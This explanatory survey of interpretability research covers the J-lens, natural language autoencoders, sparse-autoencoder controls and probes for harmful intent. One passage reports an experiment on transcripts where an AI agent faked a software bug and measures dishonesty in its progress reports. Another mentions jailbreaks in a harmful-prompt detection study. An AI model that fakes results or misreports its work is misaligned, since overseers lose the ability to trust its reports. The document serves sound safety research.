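Some tasks use the same information without relying on the J-space. For example, Claude kept writing in Spanish after the swap to "French". The researchers repeated that experiment with eight passages and more questions. Claude's answer changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour" when it was asked for the word for "hello" in the passage's language, and from the peseta to the franc when it was asked for the country's currency before the euro. But it still detected when a French sentence interrupted a Spanish passage.

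"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, including those where the swap had no effect. Interpreting a word's appearance in the J-lens therefore requires the same caution as interpreting a successful probe.

In other cases, the information enters the J-space only when a question requires it. Claude can continue a text whose lines are all about the same length, so it must keep track of how many characters it has written. While it does this, no numbers appear in the J-lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties doesn't change where it breaks the line. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the swap changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

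The researchers also removed most of the J-space's contents at once. They ablated the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. They tested Sonnet 4.5 this way on 14 tasks and compared it with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

| Almost unaffected | Fell well below Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Questions with an unspoken intermediate step |
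| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions without answer options |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation and summarising |
| Classifying a text as positive or negative | Completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

Ablation also reduced performance on school mathematics problems much less when Claude could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. This fits the idea that a model can store intermediate results in its text instead of its activations.

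Gurnee and colleagues describe the spared tasks as automatic and the impaired ones as flexible, but they cannot reliably predict which group a new task will belong to. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as not needing the J-space, which would make the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space true by definition. The experiments do show that removing a small part of the activations can badly damage some abilities while leaving others intact.

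### How much the J-space holds

The J-space component never explained more than 10% of the variance of Claude's activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. *J-Space* points out that this does not mean the component occupies 10% of the model's dimensions or holds 10% of its information. Most of the variance comes from other features, many of which track grammar and other routine properties of the text.

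To estimate capacity, the researchers added J-lens directions to the rebuilt activation one at a time until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this happened at about 25 directions. These may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, since "whale", "fish" and "ocean" may all be part of one. When Claude read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any position, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were already present within the first few words, including those it had not yet read. Claude seems to have represented the category through its members.

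A small store that many processes can use resembles the "global workspace" described in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when the brain makes it widely available. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues discuss this parallel in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache also stress differences, such as Claude's lack of a body and of a lasting memory of events. The experiments do not establish whether Claude has experiences.

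### Replications outside Anthropic

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) reports a replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They built their J-lens from only 25 samples of text.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
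| Words in one language as steps towards an answer in another | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Recognising a misspelled word | Replicated |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Swapping a silently chosen item | Weak but positive effect |
| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The result on two-step questions matters most because it makes the sceptic's explanation plausible again. If "France" and "Paris" have related directions, swapping "France" may work only because it partly swaps "Paris". Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and contained many such pairs. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, which is evidence against this explanation for Claude but not for Qwen. The failures on rhymes and arithmetic may be due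 to Qwen's weaker abilities or to mistakes in the experiment.

Nanda nonetheless considers the replication successful on the core claims and thinks the evidence for some kind of internal working memory is overwhelming. That judgment relies heavily on Anthropic's own experiments, since the Qwen results are mixed.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a clearer failure on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and using 150 samples of text instead of 30 made little difference. This comparison alone is not decisive, because the J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token and is also worse than the logit lens at doing so on Claude. But the post reports that the J-lens did worse even on the task where the theory predicts it should do better. GPT-2 is far weaker than Claude, and Gurnee and colleagues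 don't know whether small models have a comparable J-space.

### Single words and noisy layers

The J-lens can only identify concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. The list of words it produces also doesn't show how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to three.

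Qwen's vocabulary shows how much this limit can hide, because some of its tokens are whole Chinese phrases. On ambiguous sentences, Nanda's team found tokens that mean "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Qwen normally recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but when the researchers steered against these tokens, it praised the egg as a healthy breakfast. The results are preliminary, and such steering may simply damage the model. If the results hold up, a model with an English vocabulary may have the same concept but no single token that the J-lens could use to show it.

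Another objection is that the J-lens produces mostly noise in about the first third of a model. Either those layers contain little that the model could put into words, or the lens fails to read what is there. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation with a method that doesn't depend on the J-lens. They mixed the input vectors for two country names in varying proportions and gave Claude the result. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it settled close to one country or the other. The J-lens begins to give readable words at roughly the same depth, so something seems to change there.

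Improved lenses provide evidence for the second explanation. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the Jacobians are computed so that errors spread less from layer to layer. The R-lens gives clearer words in early layers and sometimes detects relevant concepts that the J-lens misses.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced the J++ lens, from a project led by Kola Ayonrinde. It adopts the R-lens's change and sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, with a separate average Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines these Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. It still uses one matrix per layer, so it is as easy to apply as the original. In preliminary tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, so at least some of the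 noise comes from the method and not from the model.

### Is the J-space a by-product of training?

The swaps are strong evidence that the J-space plays a role in Claude's reasoning. On the spider prompt, the model is not about to say "spider", but changing the "spider" direction changes its answer. Finding the J-space would not be enough to show this, because training rewards a language model for predicting words, so some of its internal directions would probably be related to words even if they played no role in its reasoning.

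However, a direction that arose as a by-product can still be useful. Nanda suggests one way this could happen. Many parts of a model may need to store or read the concept of basketball, and it helps if they all use the same direction, but almost any direction would do. Each training step may strengthen a somewhat arbitrary direction. Because some texts also require the model to output "basketball", these directions may point slightly towards the one that produces the word. Over many steps, this shared component adds up and the other differences cancel out. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it yet.

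The J-space already exists before the training that turns a language model into an assistant, but that training changes its contents. When a user wrote that they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol and that their pain was gone, the J-lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the finished model before the end of the message. In the earlier version, it showed only words such as "pain" and "feels" at the same position.

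Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether training a model's words would change its silent reasoning. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections based on ethical principles. They then gave it transcripts in which an AI agent had faked a software bug, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect. The training lowered its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. When they ablated 176 J-lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The same ablation made no difference to the model without this training.

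The ablation is good evidence that the improvement depended on those directions. Nanda thinks the experiment provides little evidence about the J-space theory in particular, since other theories of how models work could also have motivated such training.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids the single-word limit by training a model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the activation reconstructor is trained to recover the activation from this text alone. The pair works like a sparse autoencoder, but with a written description in place of the list of feature values.

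1. The researchers take an activation h from a middle or late layer and scale it to length 1.
2. They insert it into the describer's prompt, in place of the vector for one token. The describer writes a description z, which can be up to about 500 tokens long.
3. The rebuilder reads z and produces an estimate of the activation, R(z).
4. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average squared error:

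L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The rebuilder learns from the size and direction of its errors, as an SAE does. The describer is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours the ones that lead to smaller rebuilding errors.

Untrained copies can't do this. The describer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. To give the copies a warm start, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the describer to produce these summaries from activations, and the rebuilder to produce the activations from the summaries.

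The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect rebuilding scores 1. The warm start usually gives 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the rebuilder always guessed the average.

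The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the score continued to rise. The warm start prevents the garbling but also influences the descriptions, which keep the style of Claude's summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

They also checked whether the two parts had developed a hidden code. Rewording the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly. The rebuilder therefore seems to rely mainly on what the sentences mean.

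### Editing a description

An NLA also allows researchers to change an activation by editing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited descriptions through the rebuilder. The difference between the two results gave them a direction, Δ, which they added to Claude's activation at the line break:

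h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. Claude then ended the couplet with "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme.

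Since the edited text contained "mouse", the new direction may just have made Claude more likely to say that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the prompt also included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. They then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers would be penalised instead of rewarded. Claude gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind, although the edited descriptions did not tell it to. This is better evidence that the description captured information Claude was using. However, Claude's tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

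### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For example, the description of one activation from a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned a source called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the text from each description and check them against the original.

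Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, so the researchers advise reading for repeated themes.

The rebuilder is of limited use for finding false claims. On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. False claims related to the text also reduced the error more than unrelated ones, which makes sense because even the wrong book title can indicate that the text concerns Korean history.

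Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, turn this into a general objection, arguing that a description can contain enough information to pick out the right activation and still be wrong about what that activation does. They compare this to the problem of unfaithful written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that their training does not enforce faithfulness. Even so, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that the rebuilding score remains the main criterion NLA users apply.

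More training is unlikely to solve the problem. In the Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat as training continued. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased under the standard method, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. The two studies used different models and measures, so both results may be right. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that NLAs could also improve at some auditing tasks early in training, then get worse as it continued.

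Changing the method may help more. In the standard version, the rebuilder produces a single best guess, so two descriptions that fit very different ranges of activations can get the same reward if those ranges have the same average. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of invented details. Bazzani and Mossing give the describer activations from several layers and positions, and have also developed ways to reduce false claims.

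### Reading an activation or guessing from it

People use an NLA to find out what a model is thinking, but its claims about this are usually hard to check, unlike its claims about the text. The describer is a full language model, so it could infer from an activation what the text was probably about and then write what a model would plausibly think at that point. The warm start trained it on guesses of this kind written by Claude.

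Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply with two reasons to expect less guessing from the describer. The first, which they call speculative, is that it sees a single activation and not the whole text, so it has less to infer from. The second is that it gets no question that hints at an expected answer. When they compared NLAs with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer specific questions about an activation, rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by up to about ten percentage points. They accept that a describer could still report something that the activation doesn't contain.

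Other methods can partly check NLA descriptions. The descriptions mostly agreed with the SAE features active at the same point, but were often more specific than the features could confirm. An edit that changes behaviour as predicted is stronger evidence, but only for the part of the description that the researchers edited.

The J-lens leaves less room for invention because it multiplies each activation by a fixed matrix and produces a list of words with no story connecting them, though a person reading the list can still make one up. Nanda expects many false positives, both from errors in the lens and from people misreading its output, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend much the same for NLAs, and Anthropic has used both methods in this way when auditing its models.

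The J-lens also requires much less computing than an NLA. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors. Describing every token with an NLA also becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Nanda's team built a J-lens for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight processors, using four samples of text. An investigator can therefore run the J-lens over a whole transcript and use NLA descriptions only at the few positions where the listed words look unusual.

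## Testing features against controls and simpler methods

A feature's label, like an NLA's description of an activation, can be fluent but wrong. Bricken and colleagues checked labels by using them to predict where a feature is active, but a label can pass this test for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. For example, if a feature is active whenever the word "trainers" appears, a label that names the word will predict the feature's activity almost perfectly, even if the network only passes the word on.

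A high score therefore means little until researchers know how the same method would score on an untrained network. They also need to know whether a simpler method would work as well.

### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models. They used five versions of each model:

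- the ordinary trained model
- a version with random numbers in place of all the weights, matched to the mean and variance of each original matrix
- the same, but with the trained matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token, every time the token occurs

The last version removes any link between a word and the network's input, so labels for its features should do no better than chance.

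Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE. It then used each label to judge whether the feature was active on the tokens highlighted in passages. For the largest model in the study, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the version with random token vectors stayed near chance. The accuracy of the rebuilt activations didn't clearly separate trained from random networks either.

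One feature from a fully random network was active on "Stark", whether in Starkville, Tony Stark or a firm called Stark Raving Solutions. Its label wrongly described it as representing people or entities with authority over something. Although the feature was perfectly consistent, the network had learned nothing about the name or about authority.

A random network can produce tidy features because text is already sparse, in that most words are absent from most sentences. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists the few items present and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few items are present, each with a new direction that an SAE can find. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found support both for this explanation and for the idea that random networks make their inputs sparser. They leave open which matters more.

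Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks with another measure, which calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, and some features had accurate labels even though they were active on many different tokens.

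Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are useful but insufficient, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. That seems right, because the control shows only that a high average score doesn't prove a model has learned concepts. It doesn't explain away a feature like the one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to both misspelled variables and division by zero. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores did distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap between trained and random versions of their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. The scores are therefore least informative for larger models, which are the ones people most want to understand.

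### Dictionaries with random parts

Another control leaves the language model unchanged and randomises part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B. One version kept the features' directions fixed at random values and trained only the encoder. Another kept the encoder's weights random. A milder version let the directions change, but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or above.

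In the paper's headline results, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for the accuracy of their labels, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. When a single feature had to pick out a concept, the partly random SAEs scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72. When researchers used features to change one fact about a city without changing others, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72.

These near-ties are weaker evidence against SAEs than they appear, because most come from the mildest version. A direction of length 1 that keeps a component of 0.8 along its random start can still have a component of 0.6 along any direction that training favours, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically overlap by only about 0.02, so an SAE that can reach an overlap of 0.6 with a concept still has plenty of room to learn.

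The stricter versions usually did worse. The SAE with fixed directions explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained one, and scored about 0.6 at editing facts. But when the test was to pick out a concept with one feature, fixed random directions matched full training at one setting, where both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance. This makes the single-feature test a poor one for large dictionaries.

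### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They set each SAE's number of features and level of sparsity to match.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions (BatchTopK found three out of 3,200). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore get a good rebuilding score even when almost all of its features are wrong.

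Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give a mathematical reason to expect such failures. They study a simplified SAE with no sparsity penalty, whose encoder uses the same directions as its decoder. One of their examples has the same triangular arrangement as the red, green and blue directions described earlier. Each colour's reading is its own strength minus half the strength of each of the others:

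| Colour | True strength | Calculation | Reading after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Green | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.35 − 0.15 = 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.35 − 0.25 = −0.3 | 0 |

The SAE outputs only a weak red. In another example, the strongest of three features comes out weaker than one that was originally half as strong, so a reader would get their order of importance wrong.

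Cui and colleagues prove that this simplified SAE exactly recovers every feature when the features are so rare that two almost never occur together. Otherwise, recovery generally fails. They propose giving less weight in training to the dimensions where more features overlap. In their experiments, this made features easier to interpret.

No method could recover everything lost in the colour example. Equal amounts of the three colours cancel, so the activation is identical to one made from 0.4 of red and 0.2 of green. But a better encoder could at least have reported those two amounts, so the missing green is a failure of the SAE.

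### Agreement between training runs

If SAEs found the model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. The older design, with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, produced more consistent features between runs than TopK did, even at the same sparsity. This may help explain why Bricken and colleagues, who used the older design and a much smaller dictionary, found fairly close counterparts for most features.

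The two dictionaries could disagree without either being wrong, because if a model stores far more concepts than a dictionary has room for, each training run may find a different part of them. Features that appear in every run may still be wrong, since the pressure for sparsity could produce the same distortion each time. TopK was the less consistent design in Paulo and Belrose's tests, but it recovered the most true features in Korznikov's artificial data.

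Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete or universal list of what the model uses. This is strong evidence against treating any one dictionary as an inventory. It is weaker evidence against the idea that models represent concepts as directions, because the 30% of features that recur may well be such directions. A model's own neurons, an alternative unit of explanation, avoid this problem because the model's weights fix them.

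### Detecting harmful intent

A dictionary could be useful even if it were incomplete and somewhat arbitrary. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs help with the practical task of recognising when a user asks a model for help with something harmful.

The training data were activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B on about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get round a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained dangerous-looking text but asked only how many words it had. The final test used prompt sources and jailbreaks that did not appear in training.

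The researchers expected SAEs to do well on this final test. A probe that uses every number in an activation can learn accidental patterns in its training data, and a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to.

They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and above 0.999 on new ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data properly. Probes that combined up to 50 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

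Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. The AUROC fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on new ones. The SAE had evidently discarded information that the probe needed to generalise. This is a failure of the SAE, because a linear probe could read that information from the original activations.

The probe's success supports the idea that directions carry useful information, but it doesn't show that Gemma has a single feature for harmful intent. The direction the probe found may combine many concepts, such as violence, weapons and secrecy. If so, even a perfect SAE might not have a single feature matching it. Smith and colleagues consider this possible, and suspect that several causes contributed. They afterwards made research on improving SAEs a lower priority, citing this result and similar ones from other groups.

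One of those results comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues. SAE probes beat simpler probes on some datasets, which would be useful if researchers could tell in advance when to use them. The study therefore compared a toolkit of simple methods with one that also included SAEs, and found that adding SAEs brought no consistent improvement. In the post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers describe these results as substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

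Smith and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Bricken and others, whose SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology. Those probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the signs of misuse are scattered. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that a probe with an attention mechanism can also handle scattered signs, and that SAEs don't systematically beat it.

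### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on a much wider range of concepts. It used 500 concepts, taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote passages that contained it and misleading passages that used a related word in a different sense.

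In the detection task, each method had to tell which passages contained the concept. In the steering task, it had to make Gemma bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

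A fluent answer that follows the instruction but omits the concept scores 0. An answer that gets one point for the concept and two each for fluency and following the instruction scores 1.5.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
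| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature that best matched each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as the 0.914 achieved by simply counting words. Word counting's high score suggests that the task depended heavily on vocabulary, so the results may be weak evidence about abstract concepts.

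Choosing features with examples slightly lowered the steering score, so label quality can't explain the steering results. The linear probe steered even worse than the SAE, although it was among the best at detection. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore be poor at making the model write about it, whether it comes from a probe or an SAE. For someone who only wants Gemma to write about a concept, asking it directly is the better option.

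In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. They matched Gemma Scope features to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, the features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompts.

This correction is real but partial, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches between features and tags for each site and layer, and excluded rare tags. Their result shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, and that good human labels help to find them. It doesn't show that a typical feature steers well, or that a user could find a feature that steers well for a concept of their choice. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, and think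 it is more useful for checking what a feature means than for products.

### Interpretability and steering across 90 dictionaries

Researchers often choose between SAE designs by how well a language model can label their features. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether dictionaries that score well on this measure also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs, using five designs at six levels of sparsity on each of three models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They then compared every pair of SAEs, 4,005 pairs in all, using Kendall's rank correlation:

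τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A pair of SAEs is in the same order if the one with the better labels also steers better. The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The relationship was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, with a correlation of 0.54 when about 50 features were active at once. It disappeared in the densest ones. Wang and colleagues suspected that the average hid an important difference between features, since many features barely affect the output. They therefore strengthened each feature and measured the change in

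C = −(1/k)(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the k most likely next tokens. Choosing features with large changes in either direction improved steering by about 52% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among the SAE features chosen this way, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero.

So a label score is weak evidence that a dictionary will be good for steering, and almost no evidence once researchers select features by their effects. Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, found that features chosen only for how well they matched human tags had surprisingly strong effects, and that sparsity made little difference. The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues scored whole dictionaries by how predictable their features were, while Jørgensen and Hansen picked individual features that closely matched a topic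 people care about.

### Reasoning features or reasoning words

The risk of a misleading label is greatest for abstract concepts. Several groups have reported SAE features for reasoning, which they found by comparing how active features were on worked solutions and on other text. But worked solutions also contain many phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down", so a feature that only detects these phrases would also be more active on them.

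Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show why an SAE might favour such phrases. Suppose the activation for a piece of reasoning has two parts, each of length 1. One lies along the direction for "wait". The other represents the reasoning itself and is spread evenly over 100 directions, because the same argument can take many forms, so its strength in each direction is only 0.1. With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.4 and directions at right angles, the best encoding subtracts λ/2, or 0.2, from every strength and sets any negative result to zero. This leaves "wait" with a strength of 0.8 and removes the reasoning part completely.

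To test whether this happens in practice, Ma and colleagues worked with 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, mostly from the Gemma family. For each one, they ranked features by Cohen's d:

d = (average activity on reasoning − average activity on other text) / standard deviation

They took the top 100 features and tested them in two stages.

1. They inserted a few of the tokens that most activated a feature into ordinary web text that contained no reasoning. In different versions of the test, these were single tokens, short phrases, or tokens with the words that usually come before them. If the feature's activity rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations, they counted it as at least weakly driven by tokens.
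2. They gave the features that remained to Gemini 3 Pro, which guessed what each one detected and tried to prove that it wasn't reasoning. It wrote text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and reworded genuine reasoning so that the meaning stayed the same but the feature went quiet. It had up to ten rounds of attempts.

Between 45% and 90% of the features failed the first stage. The threshold of 0.2 is low, but 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect of at least 0.8 in the paper's main results. In the second stage, Ma and colleagues examined 248 features and judged that none tracked reasoning. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to the formal style of "We are given".

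The first stage is more convincing because it applies the same simple change to every feature. The second uses an adversarial search, which might also find failures in features for ordinary concepts. Karne's topic features missed some cases after simple rewording that wasn't designed to make them fail. The score of zero would be more informative if presented with results from the same search on a feature whose meaning is undisputed.

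Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the top features. Accuracy on the GPQA science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, respectively. These results are no evidence that the features help the model reason, but they don't rule it out, because pushing any feature that high could disrupt the model.

Of these failures, this one is the most relevant to features in general. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features or stored in a form that no single direction captures. If so, even a better SAE would not find a reasoning feature, because none would exist. Intermediate concepts could still have features. When Claude works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can find and swap the features for "Texas", but the inference itself may consist only of how such features act on one another.

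### Finding what nobody was looking for

Most of the comparisons that SAEs lose begin with a known concept. A researcher who can already describe harmful intent, for example, and collect examples of it doesn't much need an unlabelled dictionary of features. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, that this explains the pattern of results. They say SAEs may be worse than other methods for acting on known concepts but are especially good at revealing unknown ones.

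In DeepMind's own experiment, for example, Smith and colleagues looked at which SAE features best separated harmful from harmless prompts in an early version of their data. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Otherwise the linear probe, which outperformed the SAE, would presumably have learned them, so its near-perfect score is partly due to the SAE.

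Simpler methods can make some of these discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe over general text and read the passages that scored highest. If a probe for harmless prompts gave its top scores to passages full of questions, a reader would soon notice that it was detecting questions instead of harmlessness. But this method requires a labelled dataset to train the probe on. Without one, an investigator who suspects that a model has a hidden problem, but doesn't know what it is, can still read through the features active on a suspicious answer.

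Findings made this way are hypotheses that still need to be tested against all the controls above. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can collect examples of it, train a probe to detect it more reliably, and change the activations to see whether the model uses it. They should also search more than one dictionary, since a second one trained on the same layer may contain mostly different features.

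## Whether a model's own neurons are clear enough to read

A model's neurons are the same for everyone who studies them, and together they account for all of the MLPs' activity. But researchers turned to dictionaries because so many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In 2026, several groups measured neurons again with better tools, and some now argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

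### The neurons behind "is" and "are"

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether an explanation built from neurons has to be longer than one built from SAE features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and looked for the circuit, or set of units, that accounts for its preference for "are" over "is".

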